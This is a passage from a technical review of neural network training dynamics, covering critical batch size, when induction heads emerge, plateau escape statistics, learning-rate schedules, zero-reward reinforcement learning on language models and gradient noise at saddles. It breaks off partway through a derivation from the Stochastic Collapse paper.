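In real training runs, increasing the batch size at first reduces the number of steps proportionally, but further increases eventually stop helping, much as the theory of a single hidden direction predicts. The change is gradual, and the batch size at which it happens varies enormously between tasks. Most of the measurements count the steps needed to reach a target loss, not to leave a plateau. The best direct measurement of an escape is from small language models, where a batch 32 times larger cut the number of steps to escape to about a quarter.

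### The trade-off between steps and examples

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with one formula. If a run needs S steps and E examples to reach a given loss, then

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

Here S_min is the smallest number of steps that any batch size allows, and E_min is the smallest number of examples. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min. Since E is the batch size B times S, the formula can be split into two:

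S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

Suppose S_min is 1,000 steps and E_min is a million examples, so B_crit is 1,000. A batch of 100 then needs 11,000 steps and 1.1 million examples. A batch of 1,000 needs 2,000 steps and 2 million examples, twice the minimum of each. A batch of 10,000 needs 1,100 steps and 11 million examples, so it uses over five times as much data as the batch of 1,000 to save 900 steps.

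The formula comes from calculating how far the loss can fall in one step at the best learning rate. McCandlish and colleagues found that with a batch of B examples, the loss falls by a fraction 1/(1 + N/B) of what it would with a noiseless gradient, where N is the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, N is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components for one example, divided by the squared length of the full gradient. The researchers predicted that the critical batch size would be close to N averaged over the run.

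On a plateau the full gradient is small but the noise is not, so the noise scale should be large. In the parity example with 31 inputs and four relevant positions, the variances add up to about 15.5 and the squared length of the gradient is about 0.000027. Dividing the first by the second gives a noise scale of about 570,000 examples, so by this measure even very large batches would reduce the number of steps in proportion to their size. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation covers only one step and an escape depends on many small steps adding up.

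McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers, a language model and game-playing agents, choosing the best constant learning rate for each batch size. The formula fit most tasks well, and the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a small autoencoder to over 10 million observations for an agent playing the video game Dota 2 in teams of five. The Dota 2 figure is only a lower bound. The critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold within a single run.

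Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested the pattern more broadly in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*. They trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, data set and training algorithm, and counted the steps until the error on held-out data reached a target. For every combination, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps, then saved less and less, and finally saved nothing. The range of useful batch sizes depended on the network and the optimiser. On the same photographs, the image classifier ResNet-50 could use much larger batches than an older design, VGG-11. Adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into each new one, made no difference at small batch sizes, but it let each doubling keep halving the number of steps up to larger batch sizes.

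Shallue and colleagues usually ran about 100 trials per batch size to tune the learning rate, the momentum and any learning rate schedule. The best learning rate tended to rise with the batch size, but it followed no simple rule and in some cases fell. Tuning the learning rate at one batch size and reusing it at the others therefore favours batch sizes close to the one used for tuning. The results also depended on the training budget. Larger batches gave lower error when every run had the same number of steps, because they saw more data, while smaller batches did better when every run had the same number of epochs, because they made more updates.

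### What recent language-model experiments have changed

For language models, the noise scale has been a poor guide to the largest harmless batch, or critical batch size. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured this size directly in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained copies of a partly trained model with different batch sizes for 2 billion more tokens, then found the largest batch whose loss was within 0.01 of the losses from smaller ones. The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower.

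This rise suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them later. Merrill and colleagues tried this with the 1-billion-parameter model. They doubled the batch size twice and reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43 percent fewer steps. The two model sizes gave similar curves, which agrees with earlier findings that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data and only weakly on model size.

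Merrill and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch size grew, a common rule for Adam, and did not tune it separately for each branch. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that because the test assumes this rule, it can't identify the best learning rate for the larger batch.

Retuning the learning rate can let a wide range of batch sizes reach almost the same loss on the same number of tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. With the best learning rate for each batch size, the final losses differed by at most 0.004, although the number of steps fell from about 40,000 to about 5,000. The best learning rate grew as B^0.56, where B is the batch size, so it roughly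 tripled over this range.

The original formula also implies, contrary to many experiments, that a batch of one always makes the best use of a fixed amount of data, since E is lowest when B is as small as possible. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, notes that in runs with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the best batch size grows with the number of training tokens. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that the formula also fails under a popular schedule that holds the learning rate steady for most of training and lowers it at the end. Under that schedule, an intermediate batch size needs the least data to reach a target loss.

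Schaipp replaces the formula with a sum of separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps. Fitted to an existing set of AdamW runs, it puts the best batch size at

0.667 × D^0.566 tokens

where D is the total number of training tokens. Ten times as much data therefore calls for a batch about 3.7 times as large. For 10.4 billion tokens the formula gives about 310,000 tokens per batch, inside the range where the loss barely changed in the retuned runs. One weakness is that the same fit implies that a large enough model with enough data could predict text with almost no loss, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable.

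Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) dispute in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* that very small batches are inefficient. They trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens with batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences and tuned Adam's settings for each. All four optimisers they tried gave their lowest loss at the smallest batch sizes.

Their explanation involves β₂, a setting in Adam. Adam scales each weight's step using a running average of its squared gradients, and β₂ determines how quickly old gradients drop out of that average. If β₂ stays the same while the batch shrinks, the average covers fewer tokens and becomes erratic. Marek and colleagues instead adjust β₂ so that a gradient's contribution always halves after the same number of tokens. A β₂ of 0.95 at batch size 512 then becomes 0.9999 at batch size 1. When they applied this rule to an earlier experiment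 in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256, the difference disappeared. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) reports tuned settings for an 85-million-parameter model that change in the same direction, with a β₂ of 0.999 at batch size 64 and 0.95 at batch sizes of 1,024 and above.

If the runs behind Schaipp's formula kept β₂ fixed, that may partly explain the apparent optimum. However, the evidence for batches of one is weaker for larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, Adam with a batch of one beat AdamW with a batch of 512, but Marek and colleagues ran AdamW with standard settings they had not tuned. When they tuned the learning rates at 124 million parameters, the two performed about equally.

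A small batch can use data well and still take longer to train, because it needs more steps. With sequences of 512 tokens, training on 600 million tokens takes about 1.2 million steps at a batch size of 1 and fewer than 300 at 4,096. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully used, which can still be millions of tokens on a large cluster.

### When induction heads appear

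All these experiments compare the loss after a given amount of training, so they could miss a delay at one particular plateau. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) directly measures one transition, the abrupt appearance of induction heads early in language model training. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

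Their main model was a two-layer version of GPT-2 with 50 million parameters, which they trained on a billion tokens of English web text, using each token once. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. Separately, they varied the context size, the number of tokens per sequence, from 4 to 2,048 with 16 sequences per batch. They also trained versions with 125 million and 350 million parameters in some of these settings, and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

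To detect an induction head, Aoyama and colleagues gave the model a random string of 50 tokens twice in a row. During the second copy, they measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed the current token in the first copy. They tracked the best head's score over training and fitted three connected straight lines to it, for the initial flat stretch, the rise and the levelling off. They took the point where the first two lines meet as the emergence point.

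The number of steps to that point followed

steps = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the batch size in sequences, C is the context size and T is a constant of about 575,000. Each step processes B × C tokens, so the number of tokens grows as B^0.63 × C^0.38. Going from a batch of 16 to a batch of 512 therefore cuts the steps to about 28 percent and multiplies the tokens by about 8.9.

Doubling the context cuts the number of steps by about 35 percent, while doubling the batch cuts it by about 23 percent, even though both double the tokens per step. *On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods* (2026) treats the product of batch size and sequence length as the effective batch size, but that simplification does not hold here.

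The result for context also seems to be the opposite of what Zucchet and colleagues found on artificial recall tasks, where longer sequences lengthened the plateau. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer stretches of natural text also make retrieval harder, but that the extra tokens per step and extra repeated word pairs outweigh this. Their own test gives little support to the role of repeated pairs, because changing the share of sequences that contain them changed how steeply the score rose but had no clear effect on when the rise began.

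Model size had no significant effect on the number of steps needed. The estimated effect is close to zero, but its 95 percent interval includes both about a quarter fewer steps and about a third more for a model ten times larger.

The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates how well the law fits the data, because both counts contain the factor B × C, which varies widely and raises the correlation. When Aoyama and colleagues predicted steps for models left out of the fit, the law explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variance.

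The exponent also depends on what counts as emergence. The batch exponent is −0.59 if emergence is the point where the model starts to predict the repeated tokens correctly, rather than the point where a head starts to attend to the right place. By that measure, increasing the batch size from 16 to 512 cuts the number of steps to about 13 percent of the original.

For six settings, Aoyama and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. The averages, converted from logarithms, are:

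| Batch size | Context size | Steps to emergence | Tokens to emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million |

Increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 sequences cut the number of steps to 30 percent of its original value, a larger saving than the power law predicts. Increasing it again to 512 cut the remaining steps by only 16 percent, while the law predicts 40 percent. A curve with a critical batch size fits these three points better than a single power law. McCandlish and colleagues' formula, with a critical batch size of 54 sequences and a minimum of 735 steps, matches the first and last points and is about 8 percent too high at 128.

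Three points are weak evidence for a curve, and the middle one is imprecise. After the first 100 million tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saved a copy of the model only every 100 million tokens, which is about 760 steps at a batch size of 128. They used the same interval for all three seeds, so the close agreement between seeds doesn't remove this imprecision.

Final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64, or about 66,000 tokens, which is close to the 83,000 that Schaipp's formula gives for a billion training tokens. With batches above 64, induction heads formed in fewer steps, but the model's loss was higher after a billion tokens. At 512, the model had used over 40 percent of its data before the heads appeared, compared with about 5 percent at 16.

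Induction heads never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where over 95 percent of sequences contained no repeated pair. Aoyama and colleagues also generated text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it again. When tokens recurred at 10 percent of positions, the heads formed if the same token followed again at least 30 percent of the time, but not at 20 percent or below. In text where each token was independent of the one before it, attention never developed the induction pattern, however much repetition they added.

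### The learning rate in the induction-head runs

Aoyama and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0005 at every batch size, so their law does not show how soon induction heads could appear with the best learning rate for each batch size.

With plain SGD and a fixed learning rate, the theory of a single hidden direction predicts that a larger batch does not shorten the wait. Adam, the usual optimiser for such models, divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. When noise dominates, that size shrinks as 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so the consistent part of each step grows as √B even at a constant learning rate. The number of steps should then fall roughly as B^−0.5 and level off once noise no longer dominates. The averages in the table follow much the same pattern, with an exponent of −0.58 between batch sizes of 16 and 128 and −0.13 between 128 and 512. The levelling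 off may therefore be due to the fixed learning rate as much as to any limit on what large batches can do.

Retuning the learning rate for each batch size could show that a larger batch shortens the wait by more or less than the law predicts. Under the square-root rule, a batch of 512 would use a learning rate 5.7 times as high as a batch of 16. If 0.0005 was about right for the small batch, it was too low for the large one, so the large-batch wait was longer than necessary and the true reduction is greater. If 0.0005 was too high for the small batch, noise lengthened the small-batch wait and the true reduction is smaller.

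The learning rate schedule also differed between runs. The rate rose to its peak over the first 1 percent of training, which is about 610 steps at a batch size of 16 but only 19 at 512, and then declined along a cosine curve. If that curve ended at zero, then by the time the heads appeared, the rate had dropped to about 60 percent of its peak at a batch size of 512 but had barely changed at 16. Sweeping learning rates at each batch size, as Shallue and colleagues did for target losses, would separate these effects.

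### When a batch is too small to learn from

In some experiments, a small batch prevents learning altogether. Marino and Ricci-Tersenghi (2023), in *Phase transitions in the mini-batch size*, trained two-layer student networks to match a teacher network in which each unit has only a few connections, all with weights of +1 or −1. In three of their four designs, they trained the student without gradients, by testing a change to one weight at a time and keeping it if the error on the current batch did not rise.

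In the first design, the student was given the connections and had to learn only their signs. With three or more connections per unit, it failed below a threshold batch size and recovered every sign above it. The failed runs had stopped improving, so more training would not have helped. The threshold grew in proportion to the number of connections per unit and did not depend on the network's width.

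Marino and Ricci-Tersenghi explain this by comparing the number of unknowns with the amount of data in a batch. Training a network with N inputs, N outputs and d connections per unit means finding 2dN signs, and a batch of m examples contains 2mN numbers, so m has to grow with d. When they used a single output instead of N, each example carried much less information about the weights, and the threshold grew in proportion to dN, as the same argument predicts.

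The fourth design used SGD and showed no comparable jump. With 32 hidden units and a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 1 left the student stuck at a high loss. The final loss fell steadily as the batch size rose to about 64, then stopped falling. The loss curve showed a clear series of plateaus only at about that size.

This comparison favours large batches, because every run had a million steps, so the run with batches of 64 saw 64 times as much data. The best batch size also changed with the learning rate. Marino and Ricci-Tersenghi write the loss as the sum of the errors in a batch, not their average. If they trained on that sum, larger batches also took larger steps.

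Other networks trained with gradients do learn from one example at a time, including Marek and colleagues' language models and most of Barak and colleagues' parity networks. The few parity networks that needed larger batches were trained for a limited number of steps and were tried with only four learning rates, so they might have learned from smaller batches with more steps or a lower rate.

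## Does a run that ends at chance show that the network cannot learn the task?

A run that ends at chance shows only that the network did not escape the plateau within that number of steps, from those starting weights and with those training settings. Many such runs can succeed with more steps or a learning rate that stays high for longer. Some runs are permanently stuck, but you can't tell them from the slow ones by the loss curve alone.

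### Censoring and hazard

Suppose 16 runs train for 2,000 steps and six escape the plateau. We know only that the other ten would take more than 2,000 steps to escape, if they ever would. Statisticians call such observations censored. The success rate of 6 in 16 therefore depends on how long the runs train as well as on the network.

The hazard is the chance that a run still on the plateau escapes during the next stretch of training. If the hazard is always 20 percent per 1,000 steps, 80 percent of runs remain on the plateau after 1,000 steps and 64 percent after 2,000. So 36 percent have escaped by step 2,000, and 89 percent by step 10,000. A second network with twice the hazard would look much better at step 2,000, when 64 percent of its runs would have escaped, but only slightly better at step 10,000, when 99 percent would have.

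Even if every run fails, that can be weak evidence that the network cannot learn the task. Suppose a run still on the plateau has a 2 percent chance of escaping in each 1,000 steps. There is then a better than even chance that all 16 runs are still on the plateau at step 2,000, yet 64 percent of such runs would escape by step 50,000.

Leaving out runs that stop before escaping makes the typical escape time look too short. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) counted these runs as infinitely long when taking the median, which works if at least half of the runs escape. Dong then doubled the training budget and reran the three groups that contained unfinished runs, and each new median matched the original estimate. The median of only the runs that had escaped within the original budget was 15 to 19 percent too low.

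The hazard can change during training. None of the million parity runs described earlier succeeded near the start, so their hazard began near zero and rose. Dong trained 60 small transformers at each of several difficulty levels. On the easiest, the standard deviation of the escape times was 7 percent of their mean, so the runs escaped at nearly the same time. On the hardest, the waits after an initial delay were close to what a constant hazard would produce.

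The hazard can also fall over time, because runs with good starting weights escape first and the remaining runs are less likely to escape. Suppose that half of the runs have a hazard of 40 percent per 1,000 steps and the other half can never escape. By step 2,000, 32 percent of all runs have escaped, which is hard to distinguish from the 36 percent in the first example. By step 10,000, 50 percent have escaped, compared with 89 percent in the first example.

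*Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) describes a real case of this kind, based on 1,000 runs for each of eight very small networks. The share of unfinished runs fell only as a power of the number of epochs, much more slowly than under a constant hazard, because some starting weights led to poor local minima. In such cases, restarting from new weights works better than waiting. A restart gains nothing if the hazard is constant, and loses progress if it is rising. The random seed also affected transformers trained on addition in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), where one group of models handled longer sums well and another handled them poorly.

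### A recall task where the schedule decided the result

Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, measured how much a success rate can depend on the learning rate schedule. The network is a small mLSTM with about 78,000 parameters, which stores what it has read in a matrix. It reads a 512-token sequence that contains pairs of keys and values and is 80 percent noise. When a key comes up again, the network has to output its value. Accuracy stays near 3 percent for hundreds or thousands of steps, then climbs steeply, usually to above 90 percent. A run counts as solved once its accuracy reaches 80 percent.

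The study began as a check on an earlier report that a change to the way the network reads its memory greatly improves recall. The change, called orthogonalisation, evens out the strengths of the different directions in the memory matrix. With the original schedule, in which the learning rate falls from 0.003 to zero along a cosine curve over 2,000 steps, 9 of 16 modified networks solved the task and only 3 of 16 standard ones did. Changing the schedule alone removed most of that difference:

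| Network | Learning rate | Steps trained | Solved, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Falls to zero over 2,000 steps | 2,000 | 3 |
| Standard | Falls to zero over 4,000 steps | 2,000 | 11 |
| Standard | Falls to zero over 4,000 steps | 4,000 | 13 |
| Standard | Constant | 2,000 | 8 |
| Standard | Constant | 12,000 | 14 |
| Modified | Falls to zero over 2,000 steps | 2,000 | 9 |
| Modified | Falls to zero over 4,000 steps | 4,000 | 16 |

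The first two rows used the same 16 random seeds and the same amount of computation. All eight runs whose outcome changed went from failure to success, which would happen by luck less than 1 percent of the time. The learning rate may explain the difference. Under the longer schedule, the standard network escaped at a median of step 1,600. By that step, according to the cosine formula, the shorter schedule had cut the learning rate to about 10 percent of its starting value, and the longer one to about 65 percent.

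The threshold also affects how many runs count as solved. At a constant rate, eight of the 16 runs counted as solved and five more had an accuracy of 57 to 70 percent when training stopped at step 2,000, so 13 were above chance. The 12,000-step runs took about as long as 2,000 steps of the modified network, whose steps each take six times as long.

Orthogonalisation still helped when the schedules matched. In a separate set of 144 runs at constant learning rates, it multiplied the hazard by about 6.4 (95 percent confidence interval 3.5 to 11.7). But the standard network can represent the solution without it. When Aquino-Michaels gradually removed it over the last 30 percent of training, 12 of 16 runs ended as standard networks with at least 95 percent accuracy. The standard network's failures therefore came from training.

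Aquino-Michaels also trained the standard network with five batch sizes from 4 to 64 and three constant learning rates, with eight runs for each combination. The fitted hazard is proportional to

η^3.0 × (η²/B)^−1.65

where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and η²/B measures the gradient noise added to the weights. The exponents are elasticities. With noise held fixed, a 1 percent higher learning rate raises the hazard by about 3 percent, and with the learning rate held fixed, 1 percent more noise lowers it by about 1.65 percent.

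Doubling the batch size without changing the learning rate therefore roughly triples the hazard. Doubling the learning rate at the same batch size barely changes the hazard, because the faster movement and the extra noise nearly cancel. Doubling the learning rate while quadrupling the batch size keeps the noise the same and multiplies the hazard by about eight.

This formula describes an average trend and is based on only 45 escapes. In the individual runs, the best learning rate was 0.001 for batches of up to 16 and 0.003 for batches of 32 and 64. At 0.01, 23 of the 24 runs with batches of up to 16 became unstable and fell below chance, which is a different failure from staying on a plateau. Other studies disagree about whether noise generally slows escape.

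Batch size could determine whether a task looked learnable. On a harder version with 96 symbols instead of 80, every network stayed at chance with the original schedule and a batch of 16. With a batch of 64, one of eight standard networks and five of eight modified ones solved it.

Some of the failed networks were also closer to a solution than their accuracy suggested. Aquino-Michaels fitted a linear decoder to the memory matrix and tested it on new sequences. In 13 failed standard networks, it recovered about 52 percent of the values, compared with 5 percent when given the wrong key. The networks had stored about half of the associations but had not learned to retrieve them. But an mLSTM writes to its memory even before it is trained, so some of the 52 percent may not be due to training.

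This single-author study tested one very small network on one artificial task, mostly with 8 or 16 runs per setting. With so few runs, a difference such as 8 versus 9 solved is not meaningful. The schedule result is much stronger, and it casts doubt on comparisons of network designs made at a single training budget.

### Lowering the learning rate during a plateau

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and Biroli (2022), in *Optimal learning rate schedules in high-dimensional non-convex optimization problems*, explain why lowering the learning rate early can be so costly. They studied models in which training has to find a weak signal hidden in a rough loss. In the simplest one, the signal grows exponentially with the learning rate summed over time. With 3,000 dimensions and their other settings, finding it takes about 80 units of time at a constant rate. If the rate falls as 1/√t from the start, the same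 sum takes about 1,600 units to build up.

In a harder model, lowering the learning rate too early made the loss drop at first, but the system then got stuck after recovering almost none of the signal. It was still stuck at a point when a constant learning rate would already have found the signal. A falling loss is therefore not always a sign of escape from the plateau.

d'Ascoli and colleagues saw a similar effect in a student network with two hidden units, trained on one example at a time. Lowering the rate before the escape left the error high, while lowering it afterwards removed the remaining noise and brought the error towards zero. Their advice is to hold the rate high until the escape and only then reduce it. Software that cuts the rate whenever the loss stops improving does the opposite.

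### When every answer earns zero reward

Reinforcement learning on language models can produce a plateau with no learning signal. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a checker gives each one a reward, often 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the better answers more likely. GRPO, a common method, compares the rewards of answers to the same problem, so if every answer gets a reward of 0, the gradient is zero. A network on the parity plateau accumulates a weak signal at every step, but here there is no signal to accumulate until the model happens to write a correct answer.

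In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to write programs in a language they had invented for a puzzle game. Before training, the model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. A program had to pass several tests, and the model made no progress when training rewarded only programs that passed all of them.

Sun and colleagues ended the deadlock by first rewarding the share of tests each program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1 percent of programs passing every test. Those few successes were enough for the network to learn from all-or-nothing rewards. After the switch back to these rewards, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps and then jumped to nearly 100 percent.

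The second wait was an ordinary slow plateau that more training could overcome. Each step used 768 answers, so a success rate of 0.1 percent would give about one correct answer every 1.3 steps. At a success rate of one in a billion, the first correct answer would take about 1.3 million steps on average, so extending the run would be impractical.

Saving correct programs and reusing them in later steps made the jump happen earlier, although the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the jump happen earlier but made training less stable. Partial credit does not always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the partial-credit score rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

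Easier problems can also supply the missing signal. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path in a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Four training methods, three of them designed for rare rewards, all stayed at zero. Two of the methods ran about five times as long as the others, but each step also took about five times as long, so they did not train for many more steps.

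With ordinary training, the model learned to solve the hard graphs when half of the training problems had five branches of five nodes. Problems with two branches of five nodes did not help, because the model learned to check only two branches. Problems with five branches of two nodes did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up the answer. Sun and colleagues found the same with their puzzles, where one kind of preparatory problem led to near-complete success and another of similar difficulty did not.

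Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, derive how the gap in difficulty matters. In their simplified transformer, the gradient from a problem with L steps is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

where Δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliably the model picks the right next step. At Δ = 0.5, this is 0.016 for a 5-step problem and about 10⁻¹⁴ for a 45-step one. If short problems raise Δ to 0.9, the value for 45 steps rises to about 0.0009, which is large enough to learn from.

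Their experiments on multiplication fit this account. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on 5-digit numbers stayed at zero accuracy for all 1,000 steps, although a 4-billion-parameter model learned the same task. When the training problems covered a range of lengths with small gaps, such as every length from 3 to 9 digits, accuracy rose on one length after another. With larger gaps, such as 3, 6 and 9 digits, accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero.

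*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies training problems on which a model regularly earns rewards but never improves.

### Telling a slow run from a dead one

Before extending a run, it makes sense to rule out faults that more training would not fix, such as vanishing gradients or ReLU units that output zero for every input. Gradients from single examples are a better guide than the batch gradient, whose useful part is small on a plateau even without such a fault. In the parity calculation, the single-example gradients were of ordinary size and nearly cancelled only when averaged. If gradients vanish on their way back through the layers, the early layers get almost no gradient even from a single example. The incoming weights of a ReLU unit that always outputs zero get none at all.

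| Possible fault | What to measure | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing gradients | Gradients from single examples, layer by layer | Almost zero in the early layers for nearly every example |
| Inactive units | How often each unit's output is above zero | Many units at zero for every input |
| Learning rate too high | Loss and accuracy compared with chance | Loss far above chance level, or accuracy below it |
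| Learning rate too low | Weight changes, and runs at higher rates | Weights barely move, and a higher rate escapes |
| Bug in the data or code | Results on an easier version of the task | No learning there either |

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) automates some of these checks on a single batch. It tests whether the initial loss is near the chance value, whether gradients reach every weight, whether one step changes every weight, and whether the inputs affect the output. It also tests whether the network can memorise the batch. A network can usually memorise one batch even when the task is hard, as parity is, so a failure points to a fault in the network or training code. Success doesn't rule out scrambled labels, because networks can memorise those too. Training on an easier version of the task, such as parity with two relevant positions, is a better test of the data.

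The software detected 78 percent of the bugs deliberately inserted into 191 networks from design families that were not used to develop it. But only three of 28 real bugs reported on the programming site Stack Overflow were of a kind it could detect. Loss and gradient curves may not reveal the others, since *TTrace* (2025) reports that programs with silent bugs can produce curves much like those of a correct program.

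A run can also get stuck without a bug. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), a two-layer linear network stayed permanently at the chance loss of ln K. A linear network can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, so more training steps cannot help it learn a task that requires anything else.

Earlier training can also leave a network unable to learn something it could have learned before. Dong trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on plain text, then added passages with repeated tokens, which teach induction. When Dong added the passages immediately, induction appeared after about 500 steps. After a delay of 600 steps, it took about 1,100 steps. After a delay of 3,600 steps, it did not appear in another 4,400 steps, although the validation loss had fallen smoothly throughout.

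In these stuck models, the attention heads had settled into other patterns. Resetting only the weights that determine where the heads attend restored learning in all six models, while resetting the weights that determine what they copy restored it in none. The architecture could therefore still learn induction, but training from the stuck weights did not achieve this within the training budget.

### How well internal measures predict escape

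Changes inside the network are better evidence than the loss that a run is learning slowly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that intermediate results of the correct algorithm could be read from a network's activations well before the loss fell. But the most specific measures, like those for parity, require knowing the solution in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Such measures can explain an escape afterwards, but they help little during a first attempt at a new task.

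General measures predict escape less well. Aquino-Michaels measured how well gradients from independent batches agreed in the layers that control memory retrieval. At step 600 of the constant-rate runs, agreement averaged 0.45 in runs that later escaped and 0.20 in those that did not. But no measure taken at a fixed early step predicted when a run would escape, and an attempt to pick out promising seeds early failed on new runs.

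The best predictions of timing come from a known precursor. Induction heads rely on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. In five Pythia models, Dong found that induction took about 1.24 times as many training steps to appear as this previous-token head. The same ratio predicted the timing in six other Pythia models with a median error of 5 percent. In a separate comparison, predictions from the previous-token head were off by 8.7 percent, compared with 42.5 percent for predictions from 200 randomly chosen heads.

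However, this warning comes when most of the wait is already over. If the earlier head forms at step 1,000, induction follows at about step 1,240. Measuring the earlier head once, at step 512, gave an earlier prediction, with a median error of 12.8 percent. Five of the six test models were versions of the same family trained on a cleaned copy of the same data, so the ratio may not hold for very different models. Dong presents the result as a counterexample to the finding by Baherwani and colleagues that the timing of such escapes depends on random initial weights. Both could be right, since chance may determine when the first head forms while the delay after it stays regular.

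## Does gradient noise help a network escape or hold it back?

Gradient noise can help a network escape or hold it back, depending on the shape of the loss around the plateau. If the weights are in a local minimum, they need noise to get out, and a small increase in noise can greatly shorten the wait. At an ordinary saddle, noise makes only a small difference. At some saddles, including those caused by identical or inactive units, noise can pull the weights back faster than the gradient moves them away.

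### Climbing a barrier and leaving a saddle

To leave a local minimum, the weights have to climb a barrier. Gradient descent with small steps never does this, but random steps occasionally add up to a climb. The average wait follows the Arrhenius law, which chemists use for reaction rates:

wait ∝ exp(barrier height / noise level)

For SGD, the noise level is proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. If the barrier is 10 times the noise level, the wait is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 units. Halving the batch size doubles the noise level, so the barrier is then 5 times the noise level and the wait falls to e⁵, or about 150 units.

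Hu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent*, compared this with the wait at a saddle, using a continuous approximation of SGD. For small learning rates, leaving a minimum takes about exp(C/η) steps, where C depends on the barrier and the noise. Leaving a saddle takes at most about

ln(1/η) / (2γη) steps

where γ is the strength of the steepest downward curvature. At a saddle, noise only has to supply the first push, because the distance then grows exponentially by itself. Suppose that γ is 1 and noise adds a variance of 10⁻⁶ per unit of time. The weights then take about 7.3 units to move a distance of 1. Halving the batch size reduces this to 6.9 units, a saving of 5 percent.

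In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed SGD repeatedly leaving sharp valleys before it settled in a flatter one. Stronger noise kept it moving between valleys for longer, so noise can help SGD leave a valley but also make it take longer to settle.

Hu and colleagues' laws assume that noise pushes the weights in every direction. They proved their continuous approximation of SGD only for a fixed span of time, so they did not prove that the laws give the time SGD itself takes. The approximation can also get the timing badly wrong. In one comparison by Corlouer and colleagues, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn every component of a linear task, while a simulation of the continuous equation took about 30.

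### Saddles where noise fades away

At saddles created by symmetry, gradient noise is zero in some directions. For example, if a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero and its activation function outputs zero for a zero input, every training example gives those weights a gradient of zero, so their gradients have no noise. Similarly, two identical units get the same gradient from each example, so noise does not push them apart. Close to such a saddle, the noise in these directions is roughly proportional to the distance from it.

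Noise of this kind can trap a network near a saddle that it would otherwise escape. Suppose that each step multiplies a small weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the weight grows on average. But one step of each kind multiplies it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical weight shrinks while a few become very large. Quadrupling the batch size halves the spread around the average, which changes the multipliers to 1.275 and 0.825. Their product is about 1.05, so a typical weight now grows.

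Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, derive the general condition for one weight. If the gradient makes the weight grow at rate μ and the random changes have strength ζ, the weight's logarithm typically changes at the rate

μ − ζ²/2

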